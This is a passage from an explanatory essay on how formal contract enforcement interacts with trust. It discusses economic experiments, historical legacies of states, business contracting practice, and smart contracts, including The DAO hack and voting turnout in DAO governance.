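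In the session where partners stayed together, all eight pairs cooperated in round eight, but no first mover offered a contract in round nine because no future dealings remained to assure performance. When partners changed, performance was highest in the final round, so the hope of later contracts can't fully explain why partners performed.

These results fit the model's prediction better than its mechanism. First movers could not identify partners who had cheated before, so honest second movers had no advantage in winning contracts. The model's appendix predicts that honesty will decline under those conditions, so something else must have raised the performance rate. First movers offered more contracts after rounds in which more second movers had performed, so some second movers may have felt responsible for keeping trade going.

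Bohnet and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on a group's history. They measured history with a score that rose by one for each round of weak enforcement and fell by one for each round of medium enforcement. But the score also rose by one in each of the last six rounds for every group, so it can't clearly separate a change in preferences from practice at the game.

Weak enforcement also left many opportunities to trade unused. In the last round, first movers offered only 34 of the 69 possible contracts. Second movers performed 26 of these, so those who traded could mostly rely on their partners. But only 38% of all possible contracts were performed, compared with 86% under the strongest enforcement.

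Panganiban (2015), in *To friends everything, to strangers the law?*, had 180 students in Jena play the same game once, choosing what they would do at each of nine levels of enforcement from 10% to 90%. Offers and performance broadly rose with enforcement and didn't dip at the middle levels. This is consistent with the model, because no kind of conduct had time to spread, and it suggests that any damage from middling enforcement builds up gradually.

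Weak penalties can also help in group games, where players can't turn away a known cheat. In the experiment in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (2013), small fines significantly increased cooperation even though selfish players would still have gained by defecting. Middling enforcement is a problem in the trading game because it stops buyers from screening suppliers, but group games like this one involve no such screening.

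### Habits carried into other settings

If people form habits under a set of rules, those habits should affect how they behave even where the rules don't apply. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue* (2016), tested this by having 96 people play a series of two-person social dilemmas for less than twenty minutes. For some, each round had a 7-in-8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, so they gained more by cooperating and mostly did. Others had a 1-in-8 chance, which made defecting more rewarding, and they mostly defected.

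All the participants then made one-off decisions about anonymous people. Those from the cooperative setting gave 22.7% of the money they could share to someone who had no say in the split, while the others gave 9.5%. Those from the cooperative setting also returned more to people who had trusted them with money (33.7% compared with 22.1%).

People from the cooperative setting might have shared more because they thought better of their fellow participants, so Peysakhovich and Rand ran a similar experiment online in which 237 Americans shared money with strangers who had not played the earlier game. The gap was similar, at 27.4% compared with 16.5%. In a further experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting also spent more of their own money punishing people who had been selfish towards someone else.

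These habits came from repeated dealings, so they may not carry over to contracts. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the earlier games, so we can't tell whether one setting made people more generous or the other made them less so. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two other studies in which some cooperation continued after the rules stopped supporting it but soon faded. They also cite an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Yael Baytelman in which punishment, communication or fixed repetition increased trust almost entirely by changing what people expected of each other.

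In *From good institutions to good norms* (2017), Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand tested formal enforcement by having 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public good game in groups of three. In some groups, a central authority inspected each contribution with a probability of 5% to 20% and fined people 1.5 points for every point they had kept. Even at the highest rate of inspection, the expected fine for keeping a point was only 0.3 points, while the gain was at least 0.5. Yet people contributed 83% of their points with inspections and 46% without, and the rate of inspection made little difference.

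Afterwards, members of the inspected groups gave a stranger 32.4% of a sum of money, compared with 25.3% in the other groups. The gap was clearest among people who made this decision straight after the public good game, and only 2.6 percentage points among those who first had a chance to punish someone. The habit may have started to wear off by then, though the difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

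People from the inspected groups were not significantly more willing to pay to punish a selfish stranger. Formal enforcement may therefore make people more generous without making them more willing to enforce norms themselves. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants may have become more willing to punish because they had to respond to defectors themselves in the repeated games, whereas the authority did this for participants in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues.

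Stagnaro and colleagues also surveyed 2,412 Americans and found that those with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more to strangers. Living under better institutions might have made them more generous, but generous people might also think better of institutions.

Engl and colleagues enforced cooperation in only one of two public good games. In one version, groups of four played for twenty rounds, and members lost their earnings from the enforced game in any round they didn't contribute all 20 of their points. In the unenforced game, they gave an average of 3.4 points more than members of groups without any enforcement. They gave something about as often (78% of the time compared with 76%), but gave more when they did (an average of 15.6 points compared with 11.5). Enforcement seems to have made contributors more generous without turning many free riders into contributors.

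Other groups voted each round on the minimum contribution. The average minimum rose from 7 points to nearly 18, and the spillover into the unenforced game grew from 1.1 points in the first five rounds to 4.6 in the last five. The spillover also grew when the experimenters imposed the same rising minimum without a vote. When groups voted on whether to require all 20 points or none, the spillover was modest and did not grow. Gradual tightening therefore seems to have mattered more than voting.

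People still contributed more in a single game after enforcement ended, even among strangers. But the American Economic Association's *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021), a summary of the published study, reports that they were no more trusting in later trust games. They had become more willing to contribute to a group and more optimistic about others' contributions, but not more willing to rely on one person's honesty.

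The kind of incentive may also matter. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that fines raised contributions most while they were in force, but the effects of rewards lasted much longer.

These lasting gains contrast with the Swiss experiments, in which workers put in less effort after their incentives ended. Habit may explain the difference. Many of the Swiss workers got used to putting in exactly the effort their contracts required, which was well short of the maximum. In the public good experiment, members of groups with full enforcement got used to contributing everything they had. If habit does explain both results, people whose contracts require too little could get used to doing the minimum.

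### Evidence from two old states

Dispositions can last far longer than any experiment. Peysakhovich and Rand cite research by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, which found that Africans whose ancestors came from the areas that the slave trade hit hardest still trust others less. Two studies of former states bear more directly on enforcement, and their findings seem to conflict.

*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) studies the legacy of the Kuba Kingdom, which arose in Central Africa in the early seventeenth century. The kingdom had courts, juries, a police force and taxes, while its neighbours had much less developed institutions. The paper compares people of Kuba descent with people whose ancestors lived just outside the kingdom. In games where participants could cheat to keep more money, those of Kuba descent cheated more.

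Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to follow rules when the state already enforces good conduct. A small change to the trading game gives the same result. With a *t* of 7, honest and dishonest suppliers both earn 10. But if instilling honesty costs 0.5 a year, honest suppliers earn slightly less, and their share drops from 30% to about 13% in twenty years, which buyers wouldn't notice unless enforcement failed.

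Becker, Boeckh and colleagues (2016), in *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, studied the Habsburg Empire, which had a well-respected bureaucracy and collapsed in 1918. Its old border runs through several countries in Eastern Europe, so within each country, people on both sides have since lived under the same national institutions. The study found that courts and police were more trusted and less corrupt on the formerly Habsburg side.

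The Kuba study measured private honesty, while the Habsburg study measured relations between citizens and officials, which could explain much of their apparent disagreement. A state could leave behind both trusted courts and people who are less honest when no court is involved. Becker and colleagues found no comparable difference in people's trust in each other, which fits this possibility.

Legitimacy may also matter. If people expect officials to be honest, they are less likely to offer bribes, and officials have less reason to expect bribes. This could sustain the Habsburg pattern long after the empire collapsed. People who obey a state only because they fear punishment might not pass on respect for its rules. But the comparison doesn't show whether Kuba's subjects saw their courts as less legitimate. The voting experiments are also a poor guide, since voting on a minimum contribution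 is very different from seeing a state as legitimate.

Neither historical comparison can test whether moderate enforcement does the most harm, because each compares only two broad levels of state capacity and detecting a dip in the middle requires at least three. Placing either state on the model's scale is also hard, because its position depends on how much people could gain by cheating and how often they were caught.

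Length of exposure could explain some of the difference between these studies and the experiments. People can form a habit of cooperating in less than twenty minutes, but a change in what parents teach their children may take generations to appear. An afternoon-long experiment could therefore detect the cooperation that enforcement builds but miss a slower loss of honesty.

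## Contracts and relationships between firms

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. They described Wisconsin manufacturers that seldom used the law against each other, despite having working courts, company lawyers and printed contracts. This suggests that strong enforcement does not generally wear away informal cooperation.

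Under contract law, a buyer that cancels an order for 1,000 widgets owes the seller for its expenses so far and its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff who discussed it said they often had to accept such cancellations. One lawyer had learned not to call a cancellation a breach of contract, because clients didn't think they had done anything wrong.

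Buyers and sellers often had no contract. Each sent printed forms with contradictory small print, which clerks filed without reading. A packaging manufacturer checked five days of orders in each of four years. In 1953, 75% of the orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract, and in 1956 the share was still 59.5%. Seven interviewees said their firms regularly agreed to supply whatever quantity a customer turned out to need, though such agreements were probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. None of the seven, including three company lawyers who knew the law, thought this mattered.

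These firms had considerable informal leverage. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Unhappy customers stopped ordering, and purchasing agents told each other about bad suppliers. Some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' senior managers. Much of the confidence between these firms was therefore assurance, though Macaulay also found two widely accepted norms, that firms should keep their commitments and stand behind their products.

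Some businessmen said that a carefully planned contract showed a lack of trust and would lead the other side to do only what it required. But some worried more about being held to the letter of the contract themselves, because they wanted room to change their minds. Their dislike of detailed contracts is therefore weak evidence that contracts damage goodwill. Macaulay called the findings tentative and warned that the sample, which included many machinery makers, could be misleading.

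The law still had some influence. A firm's legal position could affect a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it, and firms planned more carefully when a failure would be very costly. Among the contract cases that businesses took to the appeal courts, perhaps the most common were suits by dealers whose franchise a manufacturer had cancelled. These dealers had already lost the relationship, so they had little reason to avoid a lawsuit.

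### Strict rules for the end of a relationship

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found a similar pattern in trades that run their own courts. The National Grain and Feed Association has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896, and can expel a member that defies an award. Its arbitrators know the customs of the trade well, but Bernstein's paper *Merchant law in a merchant court* found that they don't let customs or the parties' past conduct override a written contract. Ordinary American courts often do, under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods.

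Bernstein explains this by distinguishing two kinds of norms. Relationship-preserving norms guide firms that want to keep dealing with each other, and end-game norms are the rules they want a third party to apply once the relationship is over. Suppose the bearing supplier delivers a week late three times, and the buyer lets it pass. The fourth delivery is a month late, and the buyer decides to sue and find another supplier. A court that looks at past conduct might conclude that the buyer had given up its right to punctual delivery. A buyer that expects this has a reason to protest the first delay. If the court will enforce the written delivery date regardless of past conduct, the buyer can be lenient without weakening its position later.

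Cotton traders behave much as this argument predicts. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, studied several of their private tribunals, including that of the Memphis Cotton Exchange. The exchange's ninety member firms typically handled about 75% of the American cotton trade. Its case files from 1944 to 1990 show that traders routinely accepted late payment, extended deadlines or took substitute goods, often several times, before they filed a claim. A separate board for disputes between merchants and textile mills heard only 28 cases between 1975 and 1996. In 54% of them, the parties clearly did not intend to deal with each other again, most often because a firm was in financial trouble, had changed hands or had lost the person who handled the account. Bernstein thought another 18% could fairly be included in this group.

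Arbitration also makes gossip more reliable. A trader who is falsely accused can ask why the accuser never went to arbitration, so people who invent stories risk their own reputations. Gossip in turn makes up for a weakness in arbitration. Arbitrators usually can't tell a deliberate breach from bad luck, so they award the same damages for both, but a firm that has dealt with the same partner many times often can. One merchant told Bernstein's researchers about two arbitrations. He kept quiet about a trader who had delivered late without understanding why it mattered, but told others about one who had looked for loopholes to avoid a loss.

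In the trading game, repeated dealings can't keep a supplier honest on an order it knows is its last, but arbitration with a *t* of 7 covers that order. The repeated-game model also implied that good enforcement can weaken informal deals, because a firm that cheats can fall back on enforceable contracts. In the cotton trade, expulsion and gossip make that fallback worse.

Bernstein's evidence comes from close-knit trades in which news travels fast and experienced colleagues settle disputes. A strict court might help less when firms barely know each other. According to Gillette (2004), those who want courts to apply custom reply that Bernstein has at most identified some conditions in which doing so works badly. Bernstein's studies also don't compare these trades with similar ones that have no arbitration, so we can't tell how much of the leniency depends on arbitration.

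### Surveys of many firms

The managers in Poppo and Zenger's *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?* combined more customised contracts with more relational governance. A similar pattern holds across 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations: firms that relied more on contracts also reported more trust and stronger shared norms.

The relationship between contracts and trust varies with circumstances. Cao, Li and colleagues (2018) combined 167 articles on 38,183 relationships between firms in 35 countries and found that firms' responses to hazards such as uncertainty depended on national culture, including how collectivist a country was and how far its people tried to avoid uncertainty. In data on more than 15,000 business alliances, contracts worked best when partners' behaviour was fairly predictable but their environment was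 not. Trust worked best in the opposite conditions. Huber, Fischer and Dibbern (2011), in *Governance Mechanisms as Substitutes and Complements*, followed five outsourcing projects at one global bank and identified four typical ways in which contracts and relationships affected each other. Three made them complements and one made them substitutes.

The positive correlation is good evidence that detailed contracts and trust can coexist. It doesn't show that contracts build trust, because it could appear even if contracts damaged trust. Suppose firms put more effort into both contracts and relationships when a deal is large. In the invented figures below, a detailed contract lowers the chance of high trust by ten percentage points in both large and small deals.

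| | Deals with a detailed contract | Share of these with high trust | Deals without one | Share of these with high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deals | 40 | 75% | 10 | 85% |
| Small deals | 10 | 15% | 40 | 25% |
| All deals | 50 | 63% | 50 | 37% |

A researcher who ignored deal size would find high trust in 63% of deals with detailed contracts and only 37% of the rest, and might conclude that contracts build trust. Researchers can control for size, but it's much harder to control for everything else that might lead firms to invest in both contracts and trust.

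Trust could also come first and lead firms to write detailed contracts. Managers who say they trust a partner may be describing assurance rather than trust. Relationships that ended badly may be missing from the data, because managers are more likely to answer questions about current partners.

### Varying trust and enforcement separately

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems because they control the conditions. Lazzarini and colleagues found that contracts improved conduct even on terms the contracts didn't cover. They varied the cost of contracts, so the improvement is hard to explain by trusting pairs writing more of them. But they did not vary how much people trusted each other at the start.

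In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied both trust and enforcement in 37 markets with 629 participants, mostly students in Zurich. Each market had seven buyers and ten sellers and usually lasted 15 rounds. A buyer offered a price and asked for a certain quality, and the seller who accepted chose the actual quality, from 1 to 9. Higher quality cost the seller up to 15 but was worth far more to the buyer. The pair's combined gain from trading rose from 14 at quality 1 to 71 at quality 9. Buyers saw only whether the product was worth 100 or 10, and each extra point of quality raised the chance of 100 by ten percentage points.

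No seller ever had to deliver the quality requested, so quality was always on the uncontracted margin. The experimenters changed what else the parties could rely on:

- Under weak enforcement, buyers could pay less than they had promised, and everyone got a new identification number each round, so nobody could recognise an earlier partner.
- Under medium enforcement, buyers had to pay the promised price.
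- Under strong enforcement, buyers had to pay the promised price, and identification numbers stayed the same, so buyers could return to sellers who had served them well.

To vary trust, the researchers showed buyers real results from an earlier experiment. Some saw a market in which sellers had responded to high prices with high quality, and others saw one in which sellers mostly had not. Sellers saw neither. Before trading began, buyers who had seen the first example said they expected significantly higher quality.

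| Enforcement | Buyers' initial trust | Average price paid | Average quality | Approximate joint gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | low | 8.5 | 2.5 | 26 |
| Weak | high | 11.6 | 2.6 | 27 |
| Medium | low | 16.5 | 2.3 | 24 |
| Medium | high | 33.9 | 3.7 | 35 |
| Strong | low | 17.7 | 3.3 | 32 |
| Strong | high | 43.3 | 5.5 | 47 |

The gains in the last column are calculated from the average quality and the payoff rules, and could be about 2 points too high. They show that trust and enforcement were complements. Moving from weak to strong enforcement added about 20 points when buyers were trusting and about 6 when they were not. Greater trust added almost nothing under weak enforcement and about 15 points under strong enforcement.

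Under weak enforcement, buyers promised high prices but kept their promises only 11% to 13% of the time. Sellers soon stopped believing them, so even sellers who would have returned good quality for a generous price had no generous price to respond to. A binding price solved that problem. Trusting buyers then paid more and got better quality, but many sellers took the high price and delivered the minimum. Buyers gradually learned that high prices weren't profitable on average and lowered them. By the last round, the difference in quality between high and low trust was no longer statistically significant.

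Under strong enforcement, the effect lasted. Trusting buyers paid an average of 41 to a seller they didn't know and 50 to one they had chosen to return to. They were 28 percentage points more likely to drop a seller after a disappointing product. As a result, their highest prices went mostly to sellers who provided high quality. Excluding the final five rounds, quality was 6 or higher in 88% of the trades in which they paid more than 50. Distrustful buyers started at an average price of 13. Almost every seller gives low quality at such prices, so these buyers rarely found out which sellers would have done better if paid more.

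### How beliefs select an outcome

Bartling and colleagues argue that stronger enforcement makes more outcomes possible, and that people's initial beliefs then determine which one occurs. To illustrate this with a simplified calculation using their payoffs, suppose 40% of sellers deliver a quality of 8 when paid 40, while the rest always deliver a quality of 1. At a price of 10, all sellers deliver 1. A buyer who pays 40 earns 42 from a good seller and loses 21 on a bad one. A buyer who pays 10 earns 9 from either.

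If the buyer meets a new seller every round, a price of 40 brings 4.2 on average, so the buyer does better paying 10. A buyer who wrongly thinks 60% of sellers are good expects 16.8 and starts by paying 40, but eventually learns from experience and corrects the mistake. This happened under medium enforcement.

Suppose the buyer can stay with the same seller for five rounds, and one round at the high price reveals whether the seller is good. The buyer can pay 40 in the first round, then keep paying 40 if the seller is good and drop to 10 if not. This earns 93 on average, compared with 45 from paying 10 throughout. The optimist tries it and is happy to continue. A pessimist who thinks only 10% of sellers are good expects this approach to earn 34.5, so they pay 10 throughout and see only low quality. The pessimist never sees evidence that they are wrong, much like a buyer who always insists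 on a contract and never learns which suppliers are reliable.

In Bartling and colleagues' model, low trust can last even when no one misjudges how many sellers are good. If sellers expect a buyer not to return however well they perform, even the good ones have too little reason to provide high quality in return for a high price. The buyer is then right to expect low quality. The researchers built this model after seeing the experiment's results, so the experiment is not an independent test of it.

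The findings are less sweeping than the table suggests. Under strong enforcement, quality fell sharply in the last five rounds, as the end of the market approached. The effect of trust was clearly larger under strong enforcement than under medium enforcement only when the researchers left those rounds out. In two longer markets of 25 rounds, however, quality stayed high until near the end. Buyers in the high-trust markets expected about as much of sellers as the sellers themselves did, while buyers in the low-trust markets were unusually pessimistic. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of the damage from exceptional distrust than of the benefits of exceptional trust.

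Strong enforcement, as Bartling and colleagues use the term, is also partly informal. The binding price is formal enforcement, but the fixed identification numbers let buyers reward and drop sellers themselves. Formal enforcement alone had a smaller benefit, which faded. It seems to have mattered mainly because it made the buyer's generosity credible, which informal enforcement could then build on. The contract bound the buyer, who was taking the risk of paying a good price, and left the seller free to show good faith, whereas the penalties in the attribution experiments bound the people whose trustworthiness was in question.

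In five further markets with distrustful buyers, every buyer could see how each seller had performed for everyone else. Quality rose to about the level that trusting buyers had achieved without this information. Good enough information about sellers replaced trust, because sellers had to protect their reputation with every buyer. Bartling and colleagues did not test what buyers or sellers would do after the enforcement ended, so the gains in quality don't rule out a later loss of trust.

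### What a contract does besides threaten

Many clauses in business contracts would be useful even if no court enforced them. Macaulay's interviewees used contracts to communicate within their firms. A sales manager could agree on the details with a customer, and the production manager could then use the written terms to see what to make and how to handle the most obvious problems. The contracts also kept salespeople from making concessions without permission.

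Lumineau and Henderson (2012), in *The influence of relational experience and contractual governance on the negotiation strategy*, distinguish the control function of contracts from their coordination function. In the bearing contract, damages for soft steel are a form of control, while a clause naming the person to phone when steel is running late is a form of coordination. The coordination clause tells both sides what to expect, and a supplier has little reason to find it insulting. Bernstein and Peterson, in *Managerial Contracting*, write that modern procurement contracts often set out in detail how the supplier will do the work and how the buyer will monitor it. Most of these terms have no effective legal threat behind them, but they argue that the terms can still add a lot of value.

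This distinction between control and coordination may explain some of the conflict between surveys and experiments. When researchers count the clauses in a contract, they may mostly be counting clauses that help the firms coordinate. The contracts in the attribution experiments did little except control the players, who had one simple choice to make and nothing to coordinate. This could be why penalties damaged trust in the laboratory while long contracts went with more trust between firms.

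In 2010, the legal scholars Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott used the term "braiding" to describe how firms combine formal and informal terms when they develop something new together. The firms can't specify the product in advance because nobody yet knows what will work, so their contract commits them to a process, such as sharing technical results, meeting at set milestones and referring disagreements to a joint committee. Either side can usually stop if the project looks unpromising. As they work together, each learns how capable and cooperative the other is, and both would lose time and knowledge if they started again with someone else.

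Braiding avoids much of the problem of contracts that hide who is trustworthy. The bearing contract could require the supplier's engineers to meet the buyer's every month, but it couldn't make them volunteer bad news. A supplier that volunteers bad news gives the buyer evidence of its honesty, which the buyer might never have seen without the meetings. Gilson and colleagues thought courts should enforce the commitment to the process with modest penalties. Large damages for a failed collaboration could crowd out informal cooperation, because each side would start to guard what it said.

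In Frydlinger and Hart's model, disappointed parties to a contract respond by "shading", which means cutting back on things no contract can enforce. Frydlinger and Hart propose adding guiding principles such as loyalty and equity to the contract itself, to bring the parties' expectations closer together before anything goes wrong. Suppose hospital doctors have a contract with a health authority, and a change in patient numbers costs the doctors an extra 20. The doctors think the authority should cover all of it, but the authority thinks half is fair and pays 10. The doctors feel short-changed by 10, so they start to shade. If the two sides had already agreed to share unforeseen costs equally, the payment of 10 would have given the doctors no reason to shade.

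That benefit depends on both sides understanding the principle the same way. If they had agreed only on "equity", the doctors might have expected 20 while the authority expected to pay 10. Parties therefore have to discuss what their principles would mean in particular cases, and only a fairly valuable relationship would justify the time.

Bernstein's work suggests a further difficulty. Firms write a word like "loyalty" into a contract when they expect to keep working together, but a judge may have to interpret it after they have fallen out. A supplier that has lost the buyer's business could argue that loyalty required the buyer to tolerate one more late delivery. Buyers who feared that argument might become less lenient about the first late delivery. The firms could reduce this risk by having their joint committee apply the principles while the relationship lasts, and by telling the court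 to consider only prices, dates and the hardness of the steel.

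## Communities built on smart contracts

Under an ordinary contract, a buyer can forgive a late delivery by doing nothing, because a court acts only if someone sues. A smart contract applies its terms automatically, unless the program gives someone the power to waive them. Some promoters hope this will let strangers deal with each other without trusting anyone. Critics think it will remove the leniency that helps business relationships last.

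### What a smart contract can observe

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and update under common rules. Anyone with access can add a program to it and deposit money for the program to pay out. As *Blockchain-Empowered Trustworthy Data Sharing* (2023) explains, every computer in the network keeps a copy of the program and runs it on the same inputs. They all reach the same result, so no single operator can hold back a payment. But the program runs only when someone sends it an input. *Understanding Smart Contracts* (2021) describes the belief that it can start itself as a common misconception.

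Suppose the bicycle maker puts the price of its bearings into an escrow program, and the supplier adds a deposit of 7. If the bearings pass a hardness test by the deadline, the program pays the supplier and returns the deposit. If they fail, the bicycle maker gets the deposit. The program can check who has paid in, whether a message has the right digital signature and whether the deadline has passed, but it can't examine the bearings. A tracking device could report that the crate had reached the warehouse (*Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) gives a similar example), but someone still has to test the steel and send in the result. Programmers call a source of outside information like this an oracle.

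The choice of oracle matters because a buyer that reports its own test results could fail good bearings to collect the deposit, and a supplier could pass bad ones. An independent laboratory has less reason to lie, but it can make mistakes. If its report is wrong one time in ten, a supplier that cheats loses 6.3 of its deposit on average and ends up with 9.7, while an honest supplier loses 0.7 and ends up with 9.3. Cheating then leaves the supplier slightly better off, even though the program has worked perfectly, and the deposit would have to be above 7.5 to prevent it. A dishonest supplier could also bribe the laboratory, since a false pass would let the supplier keep the full gain from cheating.

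The parties may also need to trust whoever can change the program. Milosav and Nistotskaya (2022), in *Blockchain Technology*, cite an analysis by Fröwis and Böhme, which found that two in five smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain required trust in at least one third party. This was because someone could alter what these contracts did after people had agreed to them.

Smart contracts work best when everything that matters is already on the blockchain, as money is. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) model players who deposit money and commit to programs that respond to each other's choices. Suppose four bearing manufacturers could each put up to 10 into a shared testing laboratory, but each would rather let the others pay. Each can commit to match the average of the other three contributions, rounded down. If all four do so, they can all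 contribute 10. If one instead commits to paying nothing, the average that each of the other three must match falls to 6.7, so they each drop to 6. That lowers the average again, and their contributions fall to 4, 2, 1 and finally nothing. The firm that refused to pay gains nothing, and no firm has to rely on another's goodwill.

When several outcomes fit everyone's commitments, the model assumes each player expects the one it likes best. It also assumes contributions are easy to observe. If the firms were contributing their engineers' time, they would need someone to report how hard the engineers had worked.

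### The DAO

The best-known test of a community's commitment to its code came in 2016 with The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Its investors held tokens that let them vote on what to fund. Under its terms, reproduced in Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, any description of the fund was only educational, and in any conflict "The DAO's code controls".

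The fund raised more than $150 million in May. On 17 June, as Morris (2016) reported in Fortune, news emerged that someone had taken more than $60 million, about a third of the fund's value. The program let investors split off from the fund and take ether with them. The attacker made what looked like a single withdrawal repeat, so the program paid out many times instead of once.

In an open letter that substance investor (2016) posted under the title *Ethereum*, a writer claiming to be the attacker said they had "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether by using an "explicitly coded feature", and objected to the word "theft". CryptoCoinsNews reported that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought the letter's digital signature looked wrong, so we can't be sure who wrote it. The argument is awkward regardless, because if the code was the whole agreement and allowed the withdrawals, it's hard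 to say what rule the attacker broke. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) points out that calling something a hack requires a specification of what the program was supposed to do, which The DAO lacked. Yet many people in the community shared an understanding of the deal that nobody had written into the code, and they were sure that someone had stolen the money.

They disagreed about what to do. Some developers proposed blocking the attacker's transactions. Fortune (2016) reports that a group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried to take the money back and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that the old software won't accept. Anyone running Ethereum's software could choose whether to install the change.

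In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that there was no right decision and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the choice. Ether holders would vote, with one vote per ether, to set the default option in one of the main versions of the software. According to OpenSea's *theDAO Fork*, holders of 3.96 million ether voted for the fork and holders of 0.57 million voted against. That is a majority of 87%, but the voters held only about one-twentieth of all ether.

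The fork took effect on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, from both the attacker's and the friendly hackers' contracts, into a new contract that refunded investors one ether for every 100 tokens. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that about 85% of miners, who at the time were paid to add new transactions to the blockchain, were working on the new version. Some of them had joined reluctantly. In one mining pool, 65% of the voting power opposed the fork, but the pool adopted it because the other large pools had done so and it expected the old version to die out.

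A minority kept the old version running under the name Ethereum Classic, and everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both blockchains. In their declaration of independence, they called the vote unrepresentative and asked who could decide right and wrong in a global community. Their principles include "Code is law" and a ban on reversing transactions for any reason.

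When the code produced a result that most of those who voted would not accept, the community fell back on informal judgement. It argued, held a vote with no legal force and left each operator to decide. The minority relied on informal judgement too. Nobody had to keep running the old code, so it lasted only because enough people believed in and followed "code is law", a social norm that a blockchain should never reverse a transaction.

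The fork may have strengthened that norm even among people who accepted the refund. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports that three years later, 63% of nearly 14,600 respondents to a poll about a hypothetical theft said intervention was never acceptable. But anyone could answer, and no respondent stood to lose money by opposing intervention. In *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, the lawyer Gabriel Shapiro told The Block that the crisis was a defining moment for Ethereum, and that other chains had either not faced a similar test or had responded in ways that divided their communities. A failure of enforcement can therefore either give a community practice at resolving problems together or divide it.

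### Where the trust goes

The writer Andreas Antonopoulos describes the purpose of blockchains as a "shift from trusting people to trusting math". In *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020) argue that blockchains replace trust with confidence. Someone who has confidence in a system expects it to work as usual and doesn't feel vulnerable to anyone's choices. Such confidence is close to assurance, though it can rest on mathematics as well as incentives.

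That confidence still depends on people. Developers decide which changes to the software to accept, token holders influence what gets built, and regulators can make a blockchain easier or harder to use. The operators who process transactions could also collude. In September 2019, two mining pools controlled nearly half the computing power behind Ethereum, and three controlled nearly half of Bitcoin's. When a software discrepancy split Bitcoin in two in 2013, the largest pools agreed among themselves to return to the older version.

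De Filippi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's phrase "trustless trust" to describe how people can rely on a blockchain network without having to trust any particular member of it. They accept that blockchains reduce the need to trust individuals, but think some trust has moved to the people who build and run the system. After The DAO's collapse, its investors depended on developers and miners whom most had probably never met.

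This shift doesn't show what happens to trust between a buyer and a supplier. De Filippi and colleagues suggest that confidence in a larger system can make trust between individuals easier. For example, people will take advice from a doctor they have just met because they have confidence in medical licences. A reliable escrow program might similarly encourage a buyer to try an unknown supplier. However, the attribution experiments suggest that the buyer could then credit only the program for an honest delivery. De Filippi and colleagues' argument is theoretical and doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

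Levy is more concerned about what people lose when a contract enforces itself. She describes three ways in which people use contracts that automatic enforcement leaves out:

- They include terms that no court will enforce, to make their expectations clear. Some couples' marriage contracts penalise infidelity, even though many courts refuse to apply such clauses.
- They leave terms vague on purpose, so that they can adapt as circumstances change.
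- They choose not to enforce terms that they could enforce, as the cotton traders did when they accepted late payment.

If snow delays the bearings by a day, the buyer might not mind, but a strict program will still take the supplier's deposit. The buyer could send the money back, which might show more goodwill than not claiming it, because the buyer would be giving up 7 it already had. The parties could also write the program to take the deposit only if the buyer asks for it. This would restore the buyer's choice, so Levy's criticism of lost leniency applies mainly to contracts with no human step. Vague terms are harder to accommodate, since a program can't apply a term like "reasonable efforts" unless someone judges whether the supplier has made them and reports the answer.

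Adding a judge brings back some of the problems that automation was meant to solve. *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) argued that settling disputes through a blockchain was radically uncertain and had no advantage over going to court. Levy acknowledges that automatic enforcement could help people who can't afford to sue. But the cost of suing also protects poorer people from being held to every term. She cites lenders who remotely disabled cars as soon as borrowers fell behind on their payments.

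### Who votes in decentralised organisations

Many organisations have since copied The DAO's basic design and call themselves DAOs. Members hold tokens and can vote on proposals, which a program may then carry out, but most members don't vote. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) notes that members can submit proposals continuously and that community feedback can improve them.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) measured participation in two ways. In the median DAO, votes on recent proposals represented 4.3% of all tokens, about the same as in the vote on Ethereum's fork. In data from 50 DAOs, the number of addresses that voted equalled 3.2% of the number of registered delegates (people who can vote on behalf of others). The two measures can differ widely within one DAO. If 300 of 10,000 delegates vote and together control 40% of the tokens, participation is 3% measured by delegates and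 40% measured by tokens.

Low turnout can be dangerous when a program carries out whatever the voters approve. At a turnout of 4.3%, someone with 5% of the tokens could outvote everyone who normally takes part, unless the rules require a higher turnout. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes Indexed Finance, a DAO that nearly lost money from its treasury this way. The voting rules protected the treasury only because a prominent member noticed the threat and warned the others, many of whom voted against the proposal at the last minute.

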